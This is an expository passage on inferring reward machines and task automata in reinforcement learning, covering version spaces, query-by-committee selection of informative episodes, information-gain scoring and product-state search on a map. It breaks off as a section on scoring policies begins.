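# Choosing informative episodes by disagreement among candidate task automata

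## What is a task automaton, and why can several fit the same experience?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, receiving a number, the reward, for what it does. The agent acts in an environment, which is always in some state. For a robot in an office building, the state might be the robot's position. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to earn as much reward as possible. Training is often divided into episodes, separate runs that begin in a starting state and end when the agent completes the task, fails or runs out of time.

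Some tasks give a reward only if certain events happen in a certain order. A programmer can write the rule for such a reward as a small automaton and give it to the agent. If nobody has written the rule down, the agent has to infer the automaton from its own episodes, and usually many automata are consistent with everything it has seen. The agent can keep collecting episodes as they come, or it can choose the next one so that the remaining candidates predict different endings, a strategy researchers call query by committee.

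### Reward that depends on order

Standard algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of future reward for each pair of state and action, and the estimate is useful only if the same pair is worth about the same every time.

Even in a simple coffee delivery task, the reward can depend on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current position and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small office grid in which a robot picks up coffee on one square and delivers it on another. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through a run on the same map. The robot steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, moves down two squares to the office and earns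 a reward of 1. If it had gone straight down, it would have reached the same square by the same last move and earned nothing. A table of rewards indexed by position and action would therefore need both 1 and 0 in the entry for that move.

The agent therefore needs some memory of the episode. It could keep the whole history, but Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) point out in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* that the number of possible histories becomes very large as episodes lengthen. Most of the history is also irrelevant. In the coffee task, the agent only has to remember whether it has the coffee yet.

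An event is an occurrence the agent can detect, such as picking up coffee, and is written as one symbol. The trace of an episode is its sequence of events. Steps on which nothing happens add no symbol, so the trace of the coffee run above is coffee, then office. A labelling function turns raw steps into events. Parac and colleagues study what goes wrong when that function makes mistakes, but most work in this field assumes it is perfect, as does the example below.

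A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a trace and determines whether the agent did the task or what reward it should receive. One of its states is the start state, and a rule gives the next state for every combination of current state and event. The automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues have two end states, one for success and one for irreversible failure. A trace that ends in neither is incomplete.

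A reward machine is a task automaton that outputs a reward at each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general form outputs a reward function at each step, and they call the version that outputs a number a simple reward machine. The simple version is enough here. These machines are useful because the reward becomes Markovian again once the agent considers the environment state and machine state together. Being on the square above the office with coffee and being there without it then have separate entries in the Q-table, and ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply.

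Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and that machines with more states can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. These machines cannot express a rule that requires counting without an upper bound, because their memory is finite.

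### Two episodes and four candidates

Suppose a robot's episodes consist of three possible events: c for picking up coffee, m for picking up mail, and o for reaching the office, which ends the episode. The robot does not know the task. In one episode it picked up coffee, then mail, then went to the office, and succeeded (cmo). In another it went straight to the office and failed (o). These are its only two episodes so far.

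One automaton that fits, call it A, stands for "coffee, then mail". It has three states before the office.

- In the starting state, the event c moves A to its second state. The event m changes nothing, because mail picked up before coffee does not count.
- In the second state the robot has its coffee. Another c changes nothing, and m moves A to its third state.
- In the third state the robot has picked up mail after coffee, and neither c nor m changes anything further.

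The event o ends the episode from any of these states, with success from the third and failure from the other two. The trace cmo takes A through all three states and ends in success. The trace mco ends in failure because A stays in its first state on m, moves to the second on c, and is still there when o occurs.

Three other automata fit the same two episodes. B requires both items in either order and needs four states: nothing yet, coffee alone, mail alone, and both. C requires coffee and ignores mail, so it needs only two states, one for before the coffee pickup and one for after. D requires mail to be the last pickup before the office, and it also has two states, one for "the latest pickup was mail" and one for everything else. C and B match the Coffee and CoffeeMail tasks that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use as test problems, except that those tasks also forbid the robot from stepping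 on decorations in the office grid.

| Trace | A: coffee, then mail | B: both, either order | C: coffee only | D: mail last | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmo | success | success | success | success | success |
| o | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| co | failure | failure | success | failure | not yet run |
| mo | failure | failure | failure | success | not yet run |
| mco | failure | success | success | failure | not yet run |

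An automaton is consistent if it reproduces every outcome observed so far, and all four are. The set of all automata of an allowed kind that are consistent with the observed traces is the version space. The term comes from Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, who developed the idea in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell (1997) gives the textbook definition, which carries over directly. If H is the set of allowed automata and D the set of observed traces with their outcomes, then the version space is

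VS(H, D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in D }.

Each new episode adds a pair to D and deletes the automata that got it wrong.

If H, the set of automata the learner considers, allows any number of states, experience can never determine whether a trace the agent has not run would succeed, because some automaton consistent with that experience makes the trace succeed and another makes it fail. Learners therefore cap the number of states or try smaller automata before larger ones.

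Even a tight cap leaves more candidates than A, B, C and D. "Mail at any time" also fits both episodes, and it predicts success for mo and mco but failure for co. An automaton with a single state before the office has to treat cmo and o alike, so at least two states are necessary. With two states, each of the events c and m can, in each state, either keep the automaton there or move it to the other state. This gives sixteen possible wirings, and eight of them reproduce both episodes. C, D and "mail at any time" are among the eight, and so is "an odd number of coffees", although it is an unlikely task.

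A learner rarely holds the entire version space in memory, because that would take too many computing resources. Instead, it holds and compares a smaller set of consistent automata, called the committee. In this example, the committee consists of A, B, C and D. A distinguishing trace for two candidates is one to which they assign different outcomes. The trace co distinguishes C from the other three, mo distinguishes D from the other three, and mco separates B and C from A and D.

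Some differences between candidate automata never show up in any episode. If the mail room lay beyond the coffee machine in a one-way corridor, the robot could never pick up mail first, and A and B would agree on everything it could do. More generally, *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) notes that several machines can encode the same reward, agreeing on every sequence of events the environment permits and differing on sequences it does not. Only attainable traces, which are those the agent can produce in its environment with positive probability, can separate candidates.

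This kind of ambiguity also arises when learning without observed rewards. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to recover the machine from an agent's behaviour without seeing rewards or events. They call the problem ill-posed because several machines could make the same behaviour optimal.

### Why repeating a successful episode teaches nothing

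An agent that has found cmo has a good reason to run it again because it earns a reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior. Since cmo succeeds under all four candidates, an agent that seeks only the next reward has no reason to try anything else, except that the trip could be shorter if C or D is correct.

Every member of the committee is consistent, so by definition it reproduces the outcome of every observed trace. If the task's rule is fixed and the labelling function is accurate, running cmo again will succeed as all four candidates predict, and no number of repeats will eliminate any of them. A single run of mco, by contrast, eliminates two of the four whatever its outcome. When the split is less even, there are several ways to score such tests and compare them.

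Agents do not behave identically in every episode. They often follow the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action they currently think best. Random actions occasionally produce a new trace. But a single random step usually takes the robot only one square off its route, and the policy then brings it back. Picking up the mail before the coffee requires a run of random steps in the right direction, and the chance of that falls quickly with distance.

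Parac and colleagues describe the resulting bias in their own system, which alternates between learning a machine and training a policy that exploits it. Traces collected by such a policy concentrate on near-optimal paths. The agent may gather only successful traces along one path and miss the failed and unfinished traces that reveal intermediate states and alternatives. The researchers address this by generating additional training traces from the machine they already have. As intended, this keeps rare but valid paths in the data when some observations are noisy. But the generated traces can't be used to check whether the machine is right, because the machine supplies their outcomes. For example, if the agent holds A, the traces it generates will agree with A.

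### Why taking the smallest automaton does not settle it

Most learners in this literature hold one automaton at a time, and when several fit they take the one with the fewest states. The learner of Xu and colleagues uses a solver to check whether any one-state machine fits the stored traces, then any two-state machine, and so on until one fits. They defend this preference as a form of Occam's razor, and their proof that the method eventually reaches an optimal policy relies on it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also learn an automaton with the minimum number of states, and relearn only when the current one misclassifies a new trace.

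In the example, A has three states before the office, B has four, and C and D have two each. All four share the same two endings, so counting those would not change the comparison. Choosing the smallest automaton leaves C and D tied with six other two-state automata, and it excludes A and B even though no episode contradicts either one.

Ties like this are common. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) describes the learner's target as a "(non-unique) smallest" automaton. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016), Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto measured how often ties occur. They generated random automata over two symbols, drew labelled strings from them, and had a solver list every smallest automaton that fitted. For targets with ten states, more than one smallest automaton fitted in 99 of 100 trials when the learner had 50 strings, in 43 when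 it had 100, and in 12 when it had 250. These counts understate the ambiguity because they treat automata that differ only in transitions no string has exercised as the same. The strings were also random, and an agent that keeps to one successful route would learn far less from 250 episodes.

Preferring the smallest machine has another weakness when the agent cannot see the full state of the environment and the machine has to serve as its memory. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits a 2019 method with the observation that the smallest reward machine is not necessarily the best in that setting.

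Starting with a small automaton still has an advantage. An automaton that is too simple usually leaves out a requirement, so the agent skips that step and fails, which shows the learner that the automaton is wrong. Suppose the true task is B and the agent follows the procedure of Xu and colleagues, starting with an automaton that never gives a reward. The agent happens to complete cmo, gets a reward of 1, and stores the trace because it contradicts the automaton. The smallest automaton that now fits has one state and always gives a reward at the office, so the agent goes straight there and fails. These are the two episodes of the example. If the solver next returns C, the agent tries co, assuming it is the quickest route, and fails. Every two-state automaton that is still consistent predicts success for mail alone, so the agent tries mo and fails again. No two-state automaton fits all four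 traces.

A is one of the three-state automata that fit. If the solver returns it, the agent fetches coffee, then mail, goes to the office and earns 1, as A predicts, and the next episode goes the same way. A is wrong because fetching mail first would also have worked, but as long as the agent follows A, it never tries that order and never sees the mistake. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues still holds, because it concerns the limit of long exploration and random actions will eventually produce mco. How long that takes depends on the map and on luck.

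## How is disagreement turned into a choice of episode?

Before an episode, an agent that holds several candidates can feed any trace to each of them and get its predicted outcome, so it does not have to wait for a random action to produce mco. This takes computation but no time in the environment. The agent then needs a rule for scoring each trace from these predictions, so that it can run the one with the best score. For now, we assume the robot can produce any trace it wants, although on a real map it often can't.

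The strategy dates from *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which describes a learner that trains several "students" on the same data and then asks about an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. Ideally, a question would split the version space, the set of models consistent with the data, exactly in half. For most kinds of model, the sizes of the two parts can't be computed, because training produces only individual members of the version space. But if the students are drawn at random from the version space, their split on a question approximates the split of the whole space.

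### Counting votes

Let N be the number of automata in the committee, n the number that predict success for a trace, and p = n/N. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, infer automata from strings that a target automaton accepts or rejects, and they score a string by the formula

split = 1 − 2|0.5 − p|.

The score is 0 when the committee is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. In the office example, two of the four candidates predict success for mco, so p = 0.5 and the score is 1. Only C predicts success for co and only D predicts success for mo, so each trace has p = 0.25 and a score of 0.5. The trace cmo scores 0.

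Shehab and colleagues use a count. Each of their tests is a pair of trajectories, and each candidate machine predicts either that both trajectories lead to the same machine state or that they lead to different ones. The score of the pair is the size of the smaller camp. For traces that end in success or failure, this becomes

smaller camp = min(n, N − n),

which is 2 for mco, 1 for co and mo, and 0 for cmo. The two formulas are the same rule on different scales. If p is at most 0.5, then 1 − 2(0.5 − p) is just 2p, and if p is larger the score is 2(1 − p). Either way it equals twice the smaller camp divided by N.

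A cautious agent might look instead at the number of candidates it will still have if the outcome is the less helpful one:

worst-case survivors = max(n, N − n).

The worst-case count of remaining candidates equals N minus the size of the smaller camp, so minimising it selects the same trace. Running mco leaves two candidates whatever happens, co may leave three, and cmo leaves all four. An episode with two possible outcomes can at best halve the candidates in the worst case, so identifying one of N candidates can take at least log2 N episodes, or two when there are four candidates.

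This reasoning assumes that either outcome eliminates some candidates. In the setting of Shehab and colleagues, where the learner observes an expert's policy, only one outcome does. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories, the machine must have been in different states, and every candidate that predicted the same state is eliminated. If the expert acts the same way after both, the learner can conclude nothing, because two different machine states may call for the same actions. An even split therefore removes half the candidates on one outcome and none on the other, so in the worst case all N candidates survive any test.

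### Uncertainty in bits

Counting treats all candidates as equally plausible. An agent that thinks C is more likely than B needs a score that takes this into account. Give each candidate i a weight w_i, the probability the agent assigns to its being the true automaton, with the weights adding up to 1. Shannon's entropy measures the uncertainty that these weights express:

H = −Σ w_i log2 w_i.

Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the information gained from the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. A single remaining candidate has an entropy of 0.

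Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by Shannon's measure when its object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The resulting quantity is the expected information gain, the average drop in entropy that the experiment brings:

gain(x) = H(before) − Σ_y P(y) H(after outcome y).

*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, calls Lindley's paper influential and gives the gain in this form. The agent can't know the outcome in advance, so the formula averages over the outcomes y it thinks possible. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the same quantity as an improvement in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the candidates and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The expected information gain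 is how much seeing the outcome raises the forecaster's expected score.

For the four equally weighted automata, H(before) is 2 bits. Whichever way mco ends, two candidates remain, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. The trace co succeeds with probability 1/4, which leaves only C and an entropy of 0 bits. It fails with probability 3/4, which leaves three candidates and an entropy of log2 3 = 1.585 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits, so the gain is 0.811 bits.

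### Why the gain equals the entropy of the vote

If every candidate predicts its outcome with certainty and the observed outcome is never wrong, the agent can get the same numbers without working out what remains after each outcome. A trace then sorts the candidates into groups by predicted outcome, and W_y is the total weight of the group that predicts y.

1. Outcome y occurs exactly when the true automaton belongs to group y, so the agent expects it with probability W_y.
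2. After y, every candidate outside the group has weight 0, and each survivor's weight rises from w_i to w_i / W_y.
3. The entropy after y is therefore −Σ (w_i / W_y) log2 (w_i / W_y), summed over the group. Multiplying by W_y and splitting the logarithm turns this into −Σ w_i log2 w_i + W_y log2 W_y.
4. Summing over all outcomes, the first parts add up to H(before). The expected remaining entropy is H(before) + Σ_y W_y log2 W_y.
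5. Subtracting this from H(before) leaves gain(x) = −Σ_y W_y log2 W_y.

The last expression is the entropy of the weighted vote. When all weights are equal, W_y is the share of the committee that predicts y, n_y / N, and the formula becomes the vote entropy:

vote entropy = −Σ_y (n_y / N) log2 (n_y / N).

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) derive the equality for two outcomes in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* and note that one label can then provide at most one bit of information.

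Weighting the candidates keeps the preference for small automata without discarding A and B. Suppose each extra state halves a candidate's weight, counting the states before the office. C and D, with two states each, then have weight 4/11, A has 2/11 and B has 1/11. B and C predict success for mco and have a combined weight of 5/11, so the vote is 5/11 to 6/11, with an entropy of 0.994 bits. For co the vote is 4/11 to 7/11, with an entropy of 0.946 bits.

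| Trace | Success votes | Split score | Smaller camp | Worst-case survivors | Gain, equal weights (vote entropy) | Gain, weights 2^(−states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmo | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| o | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| co | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.946 |
| mo | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.946 |
| mco | 2 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.994 |

Halving an automaton's weight for each state works for a committee of four, but over a whole version space it only weakly favors small automata, because there are so many more large ones. Two states can be wired in 16 ways, three in 729 and four in 65,536. The four-state automata would together far outweigh the two-state ones unless the penalty were much steeper.

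### Two strategies, worked to the end

The episode mco ranks first in every column of the table, so suppose the robot runs it first. If mco succeeds, B and C remain. They disagree about co, which fails under B and succeeds under C, so the robot runs co second. If mco fails, A and D remain, and the robot runs mo second, which succeeds only under D. In every case, the robot knows the automaton after two episodes.

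Now suppose the robot runs co first, perhaps because the trip is short. If C is the true automaton, the episode succeeds and the robot identifies it after one episode. Otherwise A, B and D remain, and a single trace with only two outcomes cannot separate all three. If the robot then tries mo, success identifies D after two episodes. Failure leaves A and B, so the robot needs mco as a third episode. With all four candidates equally likely, the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 episodes.

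With the weights 2^(−states), co becomes the better opening trace, even though its expected gain is lower than mco's. Starting with mco still takes two episodes whichever candidate is correct. Starting with co takes one episode if C is correct, two if D is and three if A or B is, which averages (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 episodes.

The reason is that expected information gain measures only what the next episode would reveal. After mco succeeds, B and C remain with weights of 1 and 4, and the best available test yields only 0.72 bits. After co fails, A, B and D remain with weights of 2, 1 and 4, and mo splits them 4 to 3, which yields 0.99 bits. An agent could plan the sequence with the lowest average length, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of candidates and traces. Here, starting with mco adds less than a tenth of an episode to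 the average, while an agent that starts with co has a 3/11 chance of needing a third episode. Starting with mco is therefore still better for someone who has to promise a fixed number of episodes.

### When the rules choose different traces

With two outcomes, equal weights and no noise, all the rules rank the traces in the same order, because the entropy of a two-way vote rises as the vote gets closer to even. The choice of rule starts to matter when one of these conditions fails.

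When the candidates have unequal weights, counting them and calculating information gain can favour different episodes. Suppose the agent thinks that C has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, perhaps because most tasks in this building have been plain coffee runs. Then co splits the weight in half and gives 1 bit, while mco splits it 2/3 to 1/3 and gives 0.918 bits. An unweighted count still favours mco, 2 to 1. In this case information gain leads to the faster strategy, because opening with co takes 1.83 episodes on average and opening with mco takes 2. But the gain is only as reliable as the weights. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two tests for the same condition, whose expected gains both depend on the condition's prior probability. It proposes not relying on a single fixed set of prior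 probabilities.

When a trace has more than two possible outcomes, maximising expected information gain and minimising worst-case survivors can favour different traces. Some task automata, such as those of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, distinguish success, failure and an incomplete episode. Suppose a committee of six equally likely automata must choose between two traces. On the first, three automata predict success and three predict failure. On the second, four predict success, one predicts failure and one predicts an incomplete episode. The 3–3 trace gives an expected gain of 1 bit and leaves at most three candidates. The 4–1–1 trace gives 1.25 bits but leaves four candidates with probability 2/3. An agent that maximises expected gain therefore runs the 4–1–1 trace, while an agent that minimises worst-case survivors runs the 3–3 trace. An agent that minimises the average number of survivors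 has no preference, since both traces leave three on average. The split score is undefined for three outcomes, and Bongard and Lipson note that their formula would need generalising for automata whose output is not binary.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that there is no universal agreement on what may count as a measure of the information in an experiment, and sets out minimal requirements for one. In practice, the worst-case survivors rule protects the agent against an unlucky run of outcomes and needs no weights, while the expected gain rule does better on average if the weights are roughly right.

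### Noisy outcomes

So far, one outcome that contradicted a candidate was enough to delete it. If the environment sometimes reports failure for a success, this rule can delete the true automaton, so the agent should change the candidates' weights instead. Suppose the reported outcome is wrong one time in ten and mco is reported as a success. With equal starting weights, B and C each rise from 0.25 to 0.45, A and D each fall to 0.05, and all four stay in the committee.

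The entropy of the vote is no longer the information gain, because part of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from noise, which no episode can remove. The agent has to subtract that part. Let P_i(y | x) be the probability that candidate i gives to outcome y. Then

gain(x) = H(Σ_i w_i P_i(y | x)) − Σ_i w_i H(P_i(y | x)).

The first term is the entropy of the committee's average prediction of the outcome. The second is the average of each member's own uncertainty about the outcome. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2002) uses this formula for committees of probabilistic models, such as models of which genes regulate which, and shows that it equals the expected drop in entropy over the models. When every member is certain, the second term is 0 and the formula reduces to the entropy of the weighted vote.

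For the four equally weighted automata and an error rate of one in ten, the numbers are as follows.

| Trace | Entropy of predicted outcome | Part due to noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mco | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| co | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| cmo | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, cmo would seem to provide almost half a bit of information, although all four candidates make identical predictions about it. When the noise is the same for every trace, omitting the subtraction doesn't affect the choice, because subtracting a constant leaves the order of the traces unchanged. An agent can then pick the trace with the least predictable outcome, a strategy that *Optimal experimental design* calls maximum entropy sampling.

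Noise can also vary from trace torace, since a longer route gives more chances for something to go wrong. If the outcome of co is always reliable and that of mco is wrong one time in ten, co provides 0.811 bits and mco only 0.531. Without the correction for noise, mco would still score 1 bit, and the robot would take the longer, less informative trip. Once the error rate of mco passes about 3 percent, co is more informative. The same correction applies when a person judges the traces and sometimes makes mistakes.

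Noise also gives some value to repeating an episode, which would otherwise provide no new information. After the single reported success of mco, running it again would provide another 0.21 bits, because the report might have been false. Running co would provide 0.53 bits, so the agent should still run co next.

Noisy rewards are a harder problem for a learner that requires consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that two runs with the same events may then show different rewards. No reward machine can reproduce both, so the version space is empty. Even when no two runs contradict each other, a machine that reproduces every noisy reward tends to be impractically large. The baseline method in that work samples each troublesome trace several times and replaces the rewards with estimates of their averages before it infers a machine. This takes extra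 episodes and requires an agent that can produce the same trace on demand.

### Rewards at every step

The limit of one bit per episode applies when the agent sees only success or failure. With a reward machine, the outcome of an episode is a sequence of rewards, and two candidates may predict different rewards at any step. The derivation above still holds, with W_y as the weight of the candidates that predict reward sequence y. The gain can be as high as log2 of the number of different sequences the committee predicts, but never higher than the entropy the agent started with.

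Suppose that in the office example the machine pays 1 for every pickup that brings the robot closer to success, 1 for success at the office, and 0 for everything else. The predictions for mco and cmo are then:

| Candidate | Rewards on mco | Rewards on cmo |
|---|---|---|
| A: coffee, then mail | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B: both, either order | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C: coffee only | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
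| D: mail last | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

On mco all four sequences differ, so a robot that started with these four candidates, equally weighted, would gain 2 bits and identify the automaton in a single episode. The robot's first success, cmo, would give 1.5 bits even though it ends in success under all four candidates, because it separates C and D from each other and from the pair A and B.

The benefit depends on the designer rewarding intermediate progress. If the machine gives no reward until the office, the reward sequences on mco are 0, 0, 0 for A and D and 0, 0, 1 for B and C, and the gain falls back to 1 bit.

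### How far a committee can stand in for the version space

These scores depend on the agent's committee, so a different committee can lead to a different choice. A learner that kept only the smallest automata would have a committee of the eight two-state automata that reproduce the first two episodes. Four of these predict success for co, five for mco and six for mo. With equal weights, the gains are 1 bit for co, 0.954 for mco and 0.811 for mo, so the robot would go to the office with only coffee. The argument of Seung and colleagues requires a random sample of the version space, and neither committee is one.

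The number of candidates compared matters as well as which ones are chosen. Bongard and Lipson compare only two candidates at a time in their experiments, so their split score can only be 0 or 1. They search for a good string by making small changes to existing strings, but every string that fails to cause disagreement scores 0, so the score cannot guide the search toward strings that come closer.

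A small committee also underestimates the gain from the most informative tests. With four candidates, the measured gain can't exceed 2 bits, so a trace that would sort thousands of automata into dozens of groups may score no higher than one that separates only four. Steck and Jaakkola show that when the learner is unsure about L independent parts of a model, the committee needs at least 2^L members for the measured gain to add up properly over the parts. Ten such parts would require at least 1,024 members.

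Their alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. This divergence measures how badly one member's probabilities fit outcomes drawn from the other's. The committee then needs only enough members to represent the uncertainty within the most uncertain single part, which may be as few as two. They state that this average measures disagreement, not information gain. The average is also unusable for automata that predict with certainty, because the divergence between two members that rule out each other's outcomes is infinite.

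### Can an agent gain a bit every time and still not learn the task?

Seung and colleagues give a simple case in which maximal disagreement works well. The learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is higher or lower than a given number. If the numbers are random, more and more of them fall outside the interval where the threshold can still lie. All consistent rules agree about those numbers, so the expected information gain shrinks in proportion to the interval's length. If the learner instead asks about the midpoint, where disagreement is greatest, it gains one bit every time, and after ten questions the interval is 1/1024 of its original length.

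The guarantee fails when Freund and colleagues add a second threshold. Each question now concerns one threshold or the other, and asking about the midpoint of either interval gives exactly one bit. A learner that always asks about the first threshold gains one bit per question indefinitely but never learns anything about the second, so its error on random questions stays above a fixed level. Expected information gain ignores how often each input comes up. A robot that selects traces by gain alone could likewise spend its episodes on rare cases, such as what a fifth coffee does.

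Their solution is to filter questions from a random stream instead of constructing them. The learner takes the next random input, draws two hypotheses at random from the version space, and asks for the label only if the two disagree. It stops after more than

t = (1/ε) ln(π²(k + 1)² / 3δ)

consecutive inputs without a disagreement, where k is the number of labels it has asked for so far, ε the error it will tolerate and δ the permitted chance of failure. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and ten labels so far, t is about 180. Freund and colleagues prove that if the questions selected in this way have an expected gain above some fixed positive level, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of labels. The proof assumes noiseless answers and a true rule drawn from a known prior distribution, and they carry it through for inputs that are points in space. Whether a version space of task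 automata meets the condition on the gain is a separate question.

Seung and colleagues noted that filtering slows down as the candidates come to resemble each other. Disagreements become rare, and the time needed to find one in a random stream grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error. In their setting, unlabelled inputs take almost no effort to obtain, but a robot that filters its own episodes must run each one before it can check whether the candidates disagree on the trace.

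## How does the agent bring about the ordering it wants to test?

A program that infers automata from strings, such as Bongard and Lipson's, can submit any string and get an answer. To test the trace mco, a robot has to walk to the mail room, then to the coffee machine, then to the office. If it slips onto the coffee machine too early, the episode tests a different trace. On some maps, no route produces the wanted order. The agent therefore has to find out which traces it can produce, and how reliably, before it can act on the scores.

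### Searching the map for a disagreement

Suppose for now that the agent knows the set S of environment states and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a takes it from state s to state s′. To find a trace that distinguishes two candidates, it can simulate both alongside the environment. Each state of this simulation, called a product state, is a triple (s, u1, u2) of the environment's state and the current state of each candidate.

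1. The product starts with the environment and both candidates in their starting states.
2. The agent simulates an action a, which leads to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The labelling function turns this move into an event, or into nothing.
3. Both candidates read the event and move to their next states, u1′ and u2′. The new product state is (s′, u1′, u2′).
4. If the two candidates predict different outcomes on this move, the search has found a disagreement.

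The agent can produce a distinguishing trace exactly when some chain of moves with positive probability leads from the starting triple to a disagreement. Looking for such a chain is a reachability problem, like finding a route on a map. Breadth-first search finds the shortest one by checking every triple one move away, then every triple two moves away, and so on.

Suppose automaton A requires coffee and then mail, while automaton B requires both in either order. Before the agent visits the office, A has three possible states and B has four, but only five of the twelve pairs of states can occur.

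| Shortest way to get there | A's state | B's state | Office under A | Office under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pickups | nothing yet | nothing yet | failure | failure |
| c | has coffee | coffee alone | failure | failure |
| m | nothing yet | mail alone | failure | failure |
| mc | has coffee | both | failure | success |
| cm | mail after coffee | both | success | success |

The candidates disagree only in the fourth row, so the search has to find a route that picks up mail, then coffee, and then enters the office. On the map with the one-way corridor, where mail can't come first, the robot never reaches the third row, so it can't reach the fourth. The search runs out of triples without finding a disagreement, which proves that no episode on that map can separate A from B.

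*Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same product in its proofs, with a state that the process enters at the first disagreement and never leaves. The agent cannot build that product because it pairs the agent's current machine with the true one, which the agent does not know. But an agent with two candidates in its committee knows both machines, so it can build their product.

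### How long the shortest distinguishing episode can be

If the agent could submit any string, it would need at most n1 + n2 − 2 events to tell apart two automata with n1 and n2 states that disagree on some string. To see why, pool the states of both automata, and put two states in the same group if no string of up to k events tells them apart. At k = 0 there are two groups, the states that signal success and those that don't. Each increase in k either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one will. There can be at most n1 + n2 groups, one per state, so at most n1 + n2 − 2 increases can split a group. Counting their two end states, A has five states and B has six, so the limit is nine events, though the trace mco tells them apart in three.

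On a map, a shortest route takes fewer than |S| × n1 × n2 actions. It never repeats a combination of map state and states of the two candidate machines, because the agent could cut out the loop in between. Shehab and colleagues prove a similar bound, |S| × u_max², where u_max is the largest number of machine states they allow. They use it to find the length beyond which longer expert trajectories add nothing. For their 4-by-4 grid and a patrol task with four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, although trajectories of nine steps were enough to recover the machine.

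A smaller limit applies if the agent can use any disagreement between the candidates. The grouping argument also works on pairs (s, u) if we compare only pairs with the same s, since both candidates are on the same map. It starts with at least |S| groups and can end with no more than |S| × (n1 + n2), so |S| × (n1 + n2 − 1) actions are enough. For A and B in an office of 108 squares, the product gives a limit of 3,240 actions and the grouping argument gives 1,080. Both are worst cases, and the real trip would take a few dozen moves. Both limits are on the length of a possible route, and an agent that slips may need many attempts to complete it.

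### A whole committee at once

For N candidates, the product state is (s, u1, …, uN), with one component for each candidate. For A, B, C ("coffee only") and D ("mail last"), there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of automaton states before the robot enters the office. Only six can occur, and each determines the candidates' predictions of what would happen if the robot entered the office next.

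| Shortest way to get there | Candidates predicting success | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| no pickups | none | 0 |
| c | C | 0.811 |
| m | D | 0.811 |
| cm | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| mc | B, C | 1 |
| cmc | A, B, C | 0.811 |

On a map of 108 squares, the full product has 5,184 states, but at most 648 of them can occur because the four candidates store similar information. In general, the number of product states can grow as |S| × n1 × … × nN. Ten candidates with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of states, which gives about 113 million product states on the same map.

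An agent can avoid this growth by building a separate product for each pair of candidates. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, and the 45 products have 77,760 states in total. The agent then runs each distinguishing trace through the whole committee and counts the votes. However, the shortest trace for a pair may split the committee unevenly. For B and D the search returns mo, which splits the committee 3 to 1, even though mco also separates them and splits it evenly. Here the search for A and B finds mco, but in a larger committee the best trace may not be the shortest one for any pair.

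Shehab and colleagues choose their tests without building a product. They collect up to 10,000 pairs of trajectories with a randomised depth-first search, which follows one path as deep as it goes before trying another. They then score every pair against a sample of the candidates.

### Scoring a policy instead of a trace

If the robot sometimes slips, the agent may not get the trace it wants. It therefore chooses a policy, and computes the policy's score from the trace scores in four steps.

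1. A policy π produces trace x with some probability P_π(x).
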